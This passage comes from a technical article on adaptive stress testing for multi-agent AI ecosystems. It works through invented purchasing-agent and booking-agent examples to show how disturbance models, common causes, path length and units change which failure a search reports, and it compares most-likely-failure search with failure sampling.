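# Disturbance models and plausibility priors for finding failures in agent ecosystems

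## Most-likely-failure search and what it needs to know about the world

Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses simulation to find how a system is most likely to fail. A search program controls conditions such as wind, sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles, and learns over many runs which sequences of events end in failure. It looks for the most probable of those sequences. Researchers developed the method on aircraft collision avoidance systems, where they could use statistical models of flight learned from radar data.

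Groups of AI agents (language models that take requests from people, call software tools and pass work to each other) also fail in ways that depend on their surroundings, and a tester could run the same kind of search on them. The difficulty is judging which failures are probable, because there is no accepted figure for how often a user asks for something odd, a tool returns out-of-date data, or a supplier replaces the model inside an agent. The tester has to assume some figures, and which failure the search identifies as most likely depends on them. A plausibility prior is any such assumption, whether a distribution, a bound or a ranking, that makes a search favor some failures over others.

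### Why likelihood entered the search

In many domains, an unconstrained search can almost always reach a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid that crash, so the designer of a self-driving car learns almost nothing from simulating it. A crash in which everyone else behaves normally would be worth knowing about.

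The likelihood of a failure also matters when deciding how to fix it. Designers could make a collision avoidance system step in earlier against sudden, aggressive manoeuvres, but it would then issue more alerts overall. Lee and colleagues conclude that the designer has to weigh how probable the different scenarios are. The same tradeoff applies to software agents. An agent that asks for confirmation before every payment resists forged instructions but annoys customers whose instructions are genuine.

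### The search, step by step

The tester divides a simulator into the system under test, whose failures the tester wants to find, and the environment, which is everything else. A disturbance is anything outside the system under test that the search may vary, including the behaviour of other actors such as pedestrians. A disturbance model gives the probability $p(x \mid s)$ of each disturbance $x$ when the simulation is in state $s$. The tester also defines a failure set $E$, the states that count as failures. For two aircraft, $E$ contains every state in which they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

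Each run begins from a fixed starting state. At every time step the search program picks a disturbance, the system under test responds, and the simulator returns the probability of that disturbance, a flag for failure, and a measure of how close the run has come to failure. The run stops at a failure or a time limit, and the program starts another. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a reinforcement learning method that builds a tree of past choices. It uses most of its runs on the branches that have produced the highest rewards, but occasionally tries less-explored ones.

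The goal is the sequence that solves

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E.$$

In words: multiply the probabilities of all the disturbances in a run, and find the run with the largest product among those that end in failure. Any one sequence that ends in failure is a failure path. A learning program needs feedback along the way, so the reward has three parts:

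- at each ordinary step, the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, $\log p(x \mid s)$;
- at the end of a run that fails, a fixed bonus $R_E$;
- at the end of a run that does not fail, a penalty $-d$, where $d$ is the distance by which the run missed failure.

The logarithms turn a product into a sum, which suits a program that adds up rewards. Take an invented example. An agent that issues refunds fails if a customer record is forged (1 chance in 1,000), and it also fails if the user changes the request halfway (1 in 10) and a tool then times out (1 in 20). The second path needs two things to go wrong, yet its probability is 1 in 200. The log rewards agree: about −5.3 for the second path against −6.9 for the first. (The paper credits this step to the convexity of the logarithm. What the argument needs is only that the logarithm always increases, so that the larger product has the larger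 sum.)

A failure path A beats a harmless run B only if $R_E + d > \log(p_B / p_A)$, where $R_E$ is the failure bonus and $d$ is the miss distance penalty on B. If the harmless run is a million times more probable, the bonus and the penalty must together exceed about 13.8, or the program will return the harmless run. Setting the bonus too low therefore keeps the program from reporting failures below a certain probability. Once the program has found a failure, it looks only for more probable failure paths, because the reward does not grow with the severity of the failure.

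Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent across time steps, given the current state. When the simulator hides its internal state, their program controls only its random seed, so the simulator must behave identically whenever it receives the same seeds. Language models can violate this condition because the same input can produce different answers on different runs. A tester has to either let the search control this randomness or average over it. When disturbances are continuous, $p$ is a density, so its product over a path can rank paths but is not a probability. If the search finds no failure, the tester cannot tell whether none exists or the program missed it.

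### Three different questions about failure

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes most-likely-failure search from two related tasks. Here, $\mathbf{x}$ denotes a whole sequence of disturbances.

Falsification is the search for any $\mathbf{x}$ that makes the system violate its safety requirement. It requires only a list of the actions the search may take, and no probabilities.

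Most-likely-failure analysis searches for the $\mathbf{x}$ with the highest $p(\mathbf{x})$ among those that violate the requirement. The tester needs to rank the probabilities correctly, but the answer would not change if every probability were wrong by the same factor.

Failure probability estimation asks how often the system will fail:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{\mathbf{x} \text{ leads to a failure}\}\right].$$

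This is the total probability of all failure paths, and it depends on the actual sizes of their probabilities. When failures are rare, testers use importance sampling. They draw disturbances from a second distribution $q$ that produces failures more often, then weight each failure by $p(\mathbf{x})/q(\mathbf{x})$ to correct for the change in distribution. Because the weight includes $p$, any error in $p$ carries over into the estimate. The ideal $q$ is the failure distribution, which is the disturbance model restricted to failure paths and rescaled to sum to one. Testers can't compute it in advance because the rescaling constant is $P_{\text{fail}}$, the quantity they want to estimate.

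Readers can easily mistake an answer to the second question for an answer to the third. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of every other failure. This bound applies to individual paths, but not to their combined probability. A thousand paths with a probability of one in a million each are together ten times as probable as a single path at one in ten thousand. If the thousand share a cause, they form a failure class, and an engineer would want to fix that class first. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) makes the related point that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most extreme or the most likely one, and so give a poor picture of how failures are distributed.

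A list of failures doesn't measure risk either. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, describes a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused trouble roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes trouble every five years lowers it by 0.2.

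Testers without a probability model can instead use the coverage measures that Corso and colleagues describe, which record how evenly the tested disturbances fill the space of possible ones. One such measure is the radius of the largest ball in that space with no tested point inside it. To compute it, the tester needs a distance between disturbances, which is easy to define for wind speeds but much harder for two customer complaints or two versions of a model. Coverage also treats the last-moment swerve and the ordinary lane change as equally worth testing, so it does not address the problem that led testers to include likelihood in the search.

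Koren and colleagues write that AST "requires accurate models of all actors in the scenario". It can also get stuck on a failure that is only locally the most likely. Their examples have few actors: a cart with a pole on it, a car and one pedestrian, and two or three aircraft.

### Disturbances in an agent ecosystem

An agent ecosystem consists of many AI agents, often from different developers, that act on each other, on users and on shared tools. For example, a travel-booking agent might negotiate with an airline's agent and pay through a bank's software. The tester chooses where the system under test ends. A team testing the booking agent would treat the airline's agent as a disturbance, while the airline's testers would treat the booking agent as one.

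Two searches of the preprint literature found no proposal from 2025 or 2026 for a probability distribution over the disturbances of an agent ecosystem as a whole. Neither search specifically covered models of updates or of other agents' behaviour, so a narrower proposal may well exist. The nearest work covers user requests and tool faults, using numbers its authors chose rather than measured.

Part of the trouble comes before measurement, because a probability has to be defined per unit of exposure. Forty bad replies become a rate only when someone also knows how many times a bad reply could have occurred. Different disturbances have different natural units, and AST multiplies their probabilities together. The probability of a disturbance also depends on how long a run the tester simulates. If a supplier updates its model about once a month, the chance of an update during a given ten-minute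 conversation is roughly 1 in 4,000, but over a simulated three months an update is nearly certain.

#### User actions

Software engineers call the distribution of demands that a system meets in use its operational profile. Zhao lists several possible units for reporting failures of a language model service, including the task, the conversation, the response, the token and the hour. Even the task needs a definition, since settling one billing dispute may take several turns, and the tester must decide how to count a user who gives up. One user of a program may meet a fault often and another hardly ever, because they ask for different things. A single accepted profile would therefore be wrong for many deployments, even if carefully measured.

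The published attempts do not measure usage profiles directly. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) simulates a profile from four benchmarks, weighting each subject area in proportion to the size of its dataset, and leaves profiles based on real usage data to later research. The size of a benchmark reflects what its makers collected, which may not resemble what users ask for.

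In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) extend that method to systems of several agents, producing the closest thing to a disturbance model for such systems. Their test case takes a chemical substance and returns its official hazard statements. They declare that 20 per cent of requests concern substances with one statement and 80 per cent concern substances with two or more. They also give a formula that would turn a usage log into a range for each share, narrowing as the log grows, but they had no log to use. A log alone would not have been enough, because sorting a request into one of the two groups requires already knowing the right answer. They note that a real deployment would therefore need a stand-in visible in the request, such as the size of the molecule.

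The choice of shares had a limited effect in this case. When Tunctürk and colleagues let the 20 per cent vary between 5 and 35, the range for the failure probability of their three-model system widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, and most of that width came from limited test evidence on the models. With only two coarse groups of requests, there are few ways for a profile to be wrong. A search over the content of individual requests would depend far more on the profile.

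Disturbances can also change the wording of instructions. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) rewrote the instructions for booking, support and shopping tasks at graded strengths, from swapped synonyms up to irrelevant details and corrections made halfway through. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell from 96.9 per cent on the original instructions to 88.1 per cent at the stronger of the two settings tested. The grades measure how much an instruction has changed, but not how many real users write that way. User simulators, which are programs (usually language models) that play the user in a test, have the same gap, because the frequencies of the requests they produce need not match those of real users.

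#### Tool faults

The obvious unit for fault rates here is the tool call, and Gupta uses it. Depending on the setting, the benchmark injects faults into 7.5, 17.5 or 27.5 per cent of calls, split among types such as timeouts, rate limits and truncated responses. These rates are the midpoints of round ranges such as 5 to 10 per cent, and the paper cites no measurement to support them or the mix of types.

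Small differences in the fault rate per call add up quickly over a task. If faults occur independently, an agent that makes five calls encounters at least one fault in about 32 per cent of tasks at the lowest setting and about 62 per cent at the middle one. Independence is also doubtful, because a service that is down tends to stay down for the next call. Outages per hour might therefore be a better unit. A tester who used it would get fewer affected tasks, with more faults in each.

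The assumed mix of faults may also matter. At the middle setting, agents succeeded in 79 of 80 episodes (98.75 per cent) when timeouts were the only fault and 75 of 80 (93.75 per cent) when rate limits were. This four-episode gap suggests an effect but does not establish one.

Operators who wanted to replace such settings with real rates would find some faults much easier to count than others. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tests whether agents' ability to detect a tool failure depends on the tool raising an explicit error. Error logs do depend on explicit errors, so they record a timeout but miss a price that is out of date. Gupta's own tally of faults encountered counts only explicit errors and omits truncated data, although the benchmark injected it deliberately. Rates taken from error logs would probably be too low for the quiet faults, which an agent may be least able to recover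 from.

*When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026) comes closer to working with distributions, since it treats stress on a system of several language models as a continuous random variable. It measures how the observed distribution of stress differs from the expected one, but not how often stressful events would occur in use.

#### Model and prompt updates

Modelling an update requires the probability that a release arrives in a given period and the probability that the release changes behaviour in a way that matters. For the first, exposure is naturally measured in days. For the second, it is the number of past releases, but any one model has few of these, and they differ so much that it is unclear whether they should be counted together. Old evidence also loses value when the system changes, and Zhao warns that a new configuration can invalidate a reliability claim altogether. The person running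 the test may not even know that a change has occurred. Tunctürk and colleagues called two of their three models by a general name rather than a dated version, which leaves the supplier free to change the model used under that name.

A tester who already has the new version does not need the first probability. Lee and colleagues describe a differential form of AST, which runs two simulators side by side, one with each version of the system, and searches for likely disturbances that make one version fail but not the other. Because the update is given, only the remaining disturbances need probabilities. This works for a team's own releases but helps less with a future update to someone else's agent.

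#### Other agents' behaviour

Here the tester needs the probability of each possible message or action, given the full history of the agents' interaction. For an agent that responds to what it receives, this is a model of its whole policy. Outside developers rarely have access to the prompts and tools that shape that policy, and the mix of agents in use changes as companies launch and withdraw them. Other agents may also adapt to the system under test after its release, which would make their earlier behaviour a poor predictor of how they act later.

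Tests of individual agents give a weak first approximation. Tunctürk and colleagues found that, on substances with several hazard statements, GPT-5-mini failed in 0 of 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 7 of 69 and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70. All seven Gemini failures came from repeated runs of one of the seven substances, so its average failure rate of 10 per cent may not be the chance that an agent further down the line receives a wrong list. That chance could be close to zero or far above 10 per cent, depending on how often that substance turns up in practice.

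#### Shared causes

Separate probabilities for each agent would still leave out how failures are correlated. For example, ten agents built on the same model might each have a 1 in 100 chance of misreading a certain instruction. If the chances are independent, all ten misread it together once in $10^{20}$ occasions, and a search for likely failures will never report it. If the misreading comes from a single update to the shared model, the chance that all ten misread it is 1 in 100. An event that changes many agents at once is called a common cause, and the disturbance model has to include it as a separate event.

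Agents from different suppliers can also fail from a shared cause because, as Tunctürk and colleagues observe, they often share prompt templates, sources and training data. Their model has a parameter for the fraction of the best agent's failures that come from a shared cause. With a perfectly reliable voting step, raising that fraction from 0 to 1 increased the upper end of the system's failure probability only from 6.1 to 7.1 per cent. The effect was small because the fraction applies to the failures of the strongest model, which had almost none. They varied the fraction to test its effect and did not estimate it, so the result gives little guidance for an ecosystem in which the best agents fail regularly and for the same reasons.

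## How the probability distribution decides which failure is reported

The failure a search reports can depend on how the tester writes down the distribution, as well as on the assumed probabilities. The tester chooses how much detail a path records, how many steps it has, and which units measure the disturbances. An invented example, small enough to check by hand, shows most of these effects.

### Twenty purchasing agents

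Imagine a company with twenty purchasing agents, each ordering stock for one shop. Now and then an agent orders twelve cases of an item when the shop wanted twelve bottles. The company can absorb one or two such orders. Three or more on the same day empty the supplier's warehouse, and the company counts that day as a failure. The mistake has three possible causes, with made-up probabilities:

- a faulty update to the model that all twenty agents share, which makes every one of them misread its order (1 chance in 10,000 a day);
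- a faulty bulk instruction that one user sends to all twenty (1 in 100,000 a day);
- separate misreadings by individual agents, independent of each other (1 in 100 per agent per day).

Suppose an update or a bulk instruction arrives before the agents start work. Either one settles the outcome and ends the run, so its path has just the probability in the list. A path made of separate misreadings has to name the agents involved. The probability that three particular agents misread their orders and the other seventeen do not is

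$$0.01^3 \times 0.99^{17} \approx 8.4 \times 10^{-7},$$

or about 8.4 in 10 million. A search for the most likely failure path therefore reports the update. The bulk instruction comes next, and any given trio of misreadings comes last.

### Single paths and failure classes

Twenty agents form 1,140 different trios, whose probabilities add up to about 9.6 in 10,000. Including days when four or more agents misread their orders raises the total to about 1 in 1,000. Separate misreadings as a class are therefore about ten times as probable as the update at the top of the list of paths.

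| Cause | Most probable single path | All paths with this cause | All paths, if updates are independent across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in a billion |
| Bulk instruction | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Separate misreadings | 8.4 in 10 million | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

The company would see a failure about every two and a half years, and separate misreadings would cause nine out of ten of them. A team that read only the search result would focus on testing updates before release, which prevents about one failure every 27 years.

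The path ranking scores a class $C$ by $\max_{\mathbf{x} \in C} p(\mathbf{x})$, the probability of its most probable path, and the class ranking scores it by $\sum_{\mathbf{x} \in C} p(\mathbf{x})$, the total probability of its paths. The two rankings agree when every class has about the same number of similarly probable paths. Causes that need several agents to go wrong have many paths, because there are many ways to choose the agents.

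The number of paths in a class also depends on how much detail the simulator records. If it distinguishes twelve equally likely versions of the faulty update, each version has a probability of 1 in 120,000, and the bulk instruction moves to the top of the list. This happens even though the class totals and the company itself are unchanged.

One remedy is to ask for a longer list of paths. Lee and colleagues did something similar when they compared two collision avoidance systems, keeping the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting situations, or 27,000 in all. Only 28 of these paths ended in a near collision with the newer system but not the other, and those 28 came from ten starting situations. For the purchasing agents, a list of ten would hold the update, the bulk instruction and eight of the 1,140 trios. An engineer might guess from the eight similar trios that many more exist, but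 the list doesn't show how many.

Someone also has to decide which paths share a cause. Lee and colleagues sorted their near collisions by hand and found that few had a single cause. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an alert, they were turning towards each other, and one had already changed its climb rate twice. An engineer could classify that encounter under any of these three causes, and the choice would change the class totals.

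Class totals are also more sensitive than the path ranking to some of the inputs. The probability of three separate misreadings grows roughly with the cube of the rate per agent, so if the rate is 1 in 250 instead of 1 in 100, the class total falls to about 7 in 100,000 and the update ranks first by either method. The update also ranks first by either method if the company fails only when four orders are wrong, since the total for misreadings is then about 4 in 100,000. In the path ranking, misreadings by a particular trio of agents would be as probable as the update only if each agent misread about 7 orders in 100. A tester with poor estimates of the misreading rate may thus get a stable answer from the path search and an unstable one from the class totals, but the most probable path is less useful to know than the most probable class.

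### Independence and common causes

Now suppose the tester models the twenty agents' updates as independent events. Each agent still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a faulty update on any day, so the probability that three particular agents receive one on the same day is $(10^{-4})^3$, or 1 in a trillion. The probability that any three of the twenty do is about 1 in a billion. The faulty update drops from the top of the path ranking to the bottom, and the search reports the bulk instruction instead.

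The tester could easily miss the mistake. Every agent has the same update rate in both models, so the tester cannot distinguish the models from records of agents observed one at a time. The overall failure probability falls by only about 6 per cent, because separate misreadings cause most failures and a faulty update to one agent can still combine with two ordinary misreadings. The probability that all twenty agents go wrong together falls much more, from about 11 in 100,000 with a shared update to 1 in 100,000 without one.

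Even a small amount of sharing changes the independent model's answer. If one in a hundred faulty updates reaches all twenty agents, failure through a shared update has a probability of 1 in a million, nearly 900 times the probability of three independent faulty updates coinciding.

A disturbance model that includes the common cause $c$ as a separate event treats the agents as independent only once $c$ is known:

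$$p(x_1,\dots,x_{20}) = \sum_c p(c) \prod_{i=1}^{20} p(x_i \mid c).$$

Here $c$ is either "faulty update today" or "no faulty update today". The tester must think of the cause before including it, which is the hard part when the ecosystem's agents come from different developers.

Published tests contain similar assumptions. In the crosswalk experiment in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, a car's sensors make errors in measuring a pedestrian's position and speed, and the disturbance model treats these errors as independent Gaussian noise. If a dirty lens distorted all the readings at once, the model would assign those errors a very low probability.

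Persistent faults raise the same problem over time. If a price feed is wrong on 1 check in 100 and each check is drawn independently, the probability of five wrong prices in a row is 1 in 10 billion. A distribution that depends on the current state can avoid this. Once the state records that the feed has broken down, the later wrong prices can have a probability close to one, so the whole sequence can be almost as likely as the original breakdown.

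### Path length

Multiplying probabilities makes a long path improbable even when nothing unusual happens in it. Suppose a support agent reveals a private record at the end of any ten-turn conversation. At each turn, the user gives one of two equally likely replies, and neither affects the outcome, so each particular conversation has a probability of $(1/2)^{10}$, about 1 in 1,000. If a forged login with a probability of 0.002 also makes the agent reveal the record immediately, the search reports the forged login as the more likely path, even though almost every ordinary conversation ends in the leak.

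The comparison is misleading because the user's replies didn't affect the outcome. All 1,024 conversations lead to the same failure, so that failure is nearly certain. If only one exact sequence of ten replies caused the leak, its probability would be about 1 in 1,000, and the search would correctly report the forged login instead. A low path probability can therefore mean either that the failure is rare or that the path records many irrelevant choices.

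*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives per-step probabilities that show the size of this effect. Its simulator advances in steps of 0.18 seconds. At each step, another driver does nothing unusual with probability 0.976, brakes or accelerates moderately with probability 0.01 each, and brakes or accelerates hard with probability 0.001 each. A path becomes ten times less probable if a hard slowdown replaces a moderate one, or if the path lasts 95 steps (about 17 seconds) longer with nothing unusual happening.

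The penalty increases with the number of actors. With twenty independent actors and the same numbers, the chance that all behave normally for one step is $0.976^{20}$, or about 0.61. The chance of ten such steps in a row is about 0.008, which is lower than the chance of one moderate slowdown by one driver. A search of a large agent ecosystem would therefore rank early failures above slow ones, such as an error that agents copy to each other over a week.

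Some versions of AST do not penalise ordinary steps. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) penalises each step by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance lies from its average in units of its usual spread. A pedestrian who moves exactly as expected adds no penalty, however long the walk lasts. With this penalty, the search no longer maximises the probability of a path. Under a Gaussian model, the log probability falls with half the square of the distance, so one deviation of size 3 lowers it by 4.5, while three deviations of size 1 lower it by 1.5 in total. The unsquared distance gives a total penalty of 3 in both cases, so it penalises a single large deviation less than the Gaussian model does.

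### Units

When disturbances are continuous, a search maximises a probability density, and the place where a density peaks depends on how the tester measures the disturbance. Let a tool's response delay $t$ in seconds have a log-normal distribution, which means that $u = \ln t$ is normal, here with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density in seconds is

$$f(t) = \frac{1}{t\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-(\ln t)^2/2}.$$

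The logarithm of the density of $t$ is $-\ln t - (\ln t)^2/2$ plus a constant. It is largest when $\ln t = -1$, so the most likely delay is $e^{-1}$, about 0.37 seconds. For the same tool, the density of $u$ peaks at $u = 0$, which is a delay of 1 second.

Comparing densities means comparing the probabilities of small intervals of equal width, and the choice of scale determines which widths count as equal. A 0.1-second window around a delay of 0.37 seconds is more probable than one around 1 second, but if each window instead extends 5 per cent to either side, the one around 1 second is more probable. Suppose an agent mishandles both delays, the short one because a reply arrives before the agent is ready and the long one because the agent has already sent a second request. A search that uses the density in seconds reports the short delay, whereas one that uses the density of the delay's logarithm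 reports the long one.

Rescaling a variable, say from seconds to milliseconds, multiplies the density of every draw by the same constant, so the peak does not move. The ranking of paths with the same number of random draws does not change either, but the ranking of paths of different lengths can. Lee and colleagues report a near collision 36 seconds into an encounter with a density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$, and another at 48 seconds with a density of $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$, about twelve times higher. They call such densities an unnormalised measure of likelihood. If each simulated second contributes one draw for the turn rate, measuring it in degrees per minute instead of degrees per second divides each draw's density by 60. The longer encounter has twelve more draws, so its density falls by a further factor of about $10^{21}$ and it now ranks below the shorter one.

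The choice of units can even turn the penalty on long paths into a reward. One experiment in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* disturbs a pendulum with random torques with a spread of 0.1 newton metres. The density of a zero torque is then about 4, and its logarithm is positive. An AST search on this model would gain reward at every step with a torque near zero, and would do best by delaying the failure. In newton centimetres the same density is about 0.04, so its logarithm is negative and each of those steps reduces the total reward.

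The Mahalanobis distance does not change when the tester rescales the unit, because it divides by the spread in that same unit. But it still depends on whether the tester uses the delay in seconds or its logarithm, because the average delay and the average logarithm correspond to different delays.

Another common objective combines a measure of danger with the density itself. Corso and colleagues' survey gives the cost function $c(\mathbf{x}) - \lambda p(\mathbf{x})$, where a low $c$ means that the run comes close to failure and the tester chooses the weight $\lambda$. With densities near $10^{-17}$ and a miss distance in feet, a weight of 1 would make the plausibility term negligible. The tester also has to change the weight whenever the units or the length of the run change.

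Discrete disturbances have no units, but dividing them into finer categories has a similar effect. Splitting the faulty update into twelve versions lowered the probability of each one, much as using a smaller unit lowers a probability density.

### What the most likely failure bounds

Koren and colleagues give the bound on other failures as one of two reasons for wanting to know the most likely one. For the purchasing agents, this bound on single paths is 1 in 10,000, while the total failure probability is about 11 in 10,000. With $p^*$ for the probability of the most likely failure path and $N$ for the number of failure paths, the general relation is

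$$p^* \le P_{\text{fail}} \le N p^*.$$

The upper limit is rarely useful. In the example, more than a million sets of three or more agents could fail together, so $N p^*$ is greater than 100, but a probability is never greater than 1. The lower limit is informative because it means the system fails at least as often as its most likely failure path occurs. However, a certifier who wants evidence that failures are rare needs an informative upper limit.

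The bound on single paths also assumes that the search has found the true maximum. If the search stops at the bulk instruction, the tester will wrongly conclude that every other path has a probability below 1 in 100,000, although the update path is ten times as probable. The lower limit on $P_{\text{fail}}$ still holds, because any failure path the search finds contributes to the total. With continuous disturbances, $p^*$ is a density, so it does not bound any probability.

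The bound also covers only failures that begin in one starting state, because AST fixes that state and leaves its probability out of the product. Lee and colleagues searched from many starting situations, and in one near collision they doubted that aircraft would normally get into the initial positions. The density of that encounter, $4.3 \times 10^{-11}$, was much higher than that of several others they reported. Koren and Kochenderfer instead train one search program over a range of starts and draw them uniformly, so a pedestrian standing still is as likely as one walking at 2 metres a second. For the purchasing agents, the search could start on a morning when all twenty already hold an outdated price list in their shared memory, and the rarity of such mornings would not lower the computed probability of the failure.

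### Sampling failures instead of maximising

The main alternative is to draw many failures at random, each as often as its probability warrants. This means sampling from the failure distribution,

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\mathbb{1}\{\mathbf{x} \text{ leads to a failure}\}\; p(\mathbf{x})}{P_{\text{fail}}}.$$

A hundred samples for the purchasing agents would contain about 90 days with separate misreadings, 9 with a faulty update and 1 with a bulk instruction. The misreadings would involve many different trios, so a reader could see that no particular trio matters.

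#### How the sampling works

The simplest method is to run the simulator normally and keep the failures. This works for the purchasing agents, which would fail about 11 times in 10,000 simulated days, but it becomes impractical when failures are much rarer. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) used this method to get a reference set of failures for a simulated lunar lander. Because the failure probability was about 5.6 in 10 million, this took 2 billion runs and 520 days of sampling time.

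Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer steer the simulation instead. Let $v(s)$ be the probability that a run now in state $s$ will end in failure. When a disturbance $x$ would lead from $s$ to $s'$, they choose it with probability

$$\pi(x \mid s) = p(x \mid s)\,\frac{v(s')}{v(s)}.$$

The sampler multiplies each disturbance's usual probability by the factor by which that disturbance changes $v$, the probability of failure from the current state. When these factors are multiplied along a whole path to failure, the $v$ terms cancel except for the last, which equals 1, and the first, which equals $P_{\text{fail}}$. The sampler therefore draws paths from the failure distribution. In the purchasing agents example, a faulty update raises $v$ from about 0.0011 to 1, so the sampler picks the update in 9 per cent of runs instead of 0.01 per cent. If no faulty update arrives and the sampler goes through the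 agents one at a time, it makes the first one misread its order in 15 per cent of runs instead of 1 per cent. After three misreadings, failure is certain, so the remaining agents misread their orders at the usual rate.

The method requires $v$ for every state, and the number of states grows rapidly as actors are added. For a scene with five vehicles, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer split the scene into pairs, each with the car under test and one other vehicle, and combine the pairs' estimates using learned weights. They add a network that learns from scratch where the pairs give no good estimate. Splitting the scene into pairs suits collisions, which mostly involve two vehicles. No pair of purchasing agents can cause a failure, so every pair would have $v = 0$, and any useful estimate would have to come from the extra network. Failures that need three or more participants may well be common in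 agent ecosystems.

Other samplers don't compute $v$. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) start from one run and propose another. They accept or reject the new run by comparing the two runs' probabilities under the failure distribution, corrected for how likely their program is to propose each. The unknown $P_{\text{fail}}$ appears in both probabilities and cancels. Safe runs have a probability of zero, and nearly all proposals are safe at first, so they smooth the boundary between safe runs and failures to give near misses a nonzero probability. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues train a diffusion model, a program that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, on the runs that come closest to failure. Each round, they tighten the threshold for how close a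 run must come.

These two methods need a measure of how close a safe run came to failing. The number of wrong orders would work for the purchasing agents, but it is less obvious what counts as nearly revealing a private record.

#### Reasons for preferring it

Its proponents argue mainly from systems that can fail in several ways. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues give an example with two independent standard normal disturbances, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and a system that fails when $x_1 \ge 3$ and $x_0$ is either at least 3 or at most −3. The two failure regions are mirror images, so each contains half of the failure probability. A search for the most likely failure returns the corner of one region, and a tester who sees only that result doesn't learn about the other region.

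In *RADIUM*, Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) note that a controller retrained on a narrow set of failures adapts too closely to them and becomes less robust elsewhere. They therefore sample failures, repair the controller, and sample again, since the repair changes which failures are likely. Their distribution also gives severe failures more weight, but by its formula the most severe failure gets at most about 2.7 times the weight of a borderline one with the same prior probability. They reject optimising for severity or likelihood alone because doing so gives "an incomplete picture" and makes a system behave more conservatively.

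*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that a tester who estimates the failure probability also finds failures along the way and can pick out the most probable of them, so the tester can answer all three questions about failure with one piece of work. In comparisons on shared simulators, the samplers also returned different failures than AST did.

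The most-likely-failure search is still useful as a starting point. According to *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling*, approximate knowledge of the most likely failures is often enough to choose where to sample, because random draws also pick up the contributions of nearby points. But those draws can miss more distant failures. If the tester samples only around the faulty update and never draws a separate misreading, the estimate for the purchasing agents is about 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the true figure. To prevent this, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer say the sampling distribution must give some probability to every failure that the disturbance model allows. Even then, a sampler that draws the misreadings too rarely can miss them in a small sample.

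#### Which of the distortions it removes

Sampling avoids confusing paths with classes. Separate misreadings make up nine tenths of the sampled failures because they have nine tenths of the probability. Splitting the update into twelve versions doesn't change its share, since together the versions still come up 9 per cent of the time. Someone still has to group the samples by cause, and a rare class can be absent by chance. A hundred samples would contain no bulk instruction about 40 per cent of the time.

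The sampler corrects the length effect for the same reason. It would return one of the leaking ten-turn conversations almost every time and the forged login about twice in a thousand draws, though no single conversation would be likely to appear twice.

The choice of units no longer matters in principle, because the probability that a delay falls between two given values is the same whether it is measured in seconds or on a log scale. In practice, the algorithm can make units matter again. Dawson and colleagues give a near miss a weight that shrinks exponentially with its distance from the failure threshold, so measuring cost in cents instead of dollars would almost eliminate near misses from the sample. Units also matter if the tester ends by reporting the sample with the highest density.

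Sampling does not correct the false assumption of independence, because a sampler draws failures from the disturbance model it is given. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer say that they chose their probabilities because they lacked real driving data. If updates are modelled as independent across the twenty purchasing agents, three faulty updates would coincide in only about one sampled failure in a million, and drawing more samples would estimate that wrong figure more precisely.

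## Plausibility measured against one reference distribution

However a search finds failures, someone has to decide which are too far-fetched to act on. Bank regulators faced this problem early. Since 2005, international rules from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision have required banks to test themselves against scenarios that are both plausible and severe. Finance researchers have since defined plausibility in several ways, all of which start from a single reference distribution over risk factors, the things that can go wrong. For an agent, the risk factors are the disturbances.

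An invented example helps to compare the definitions. A ticket-booking agent loses the seat if its payment service and identity check together run at least 10 seconds over their usual times. The two overruns are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations of 1 second for payment and 2 seconds for the identity check.

### Probability density

The simplest measure of plausibility is the density $p(\mathbf{x})$. To use it, a tester needs the complete joint distribution, including how the disturbances depend on each other. The ranking changes with the units used to measure the disturbances. It also cannot compare a delay, which has a density, with a faulty update, which has a probability.

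Density also favours scenarios in which every disturbance irrelevant to the failure is exactly average. This hardly matters with two disturbances, but with hundreds, the highest-density failure looks unlike almost any failure that would happen in use, because some disturbances would always be away from their averages.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance, which some versions of AST use as a penalty, has the formula

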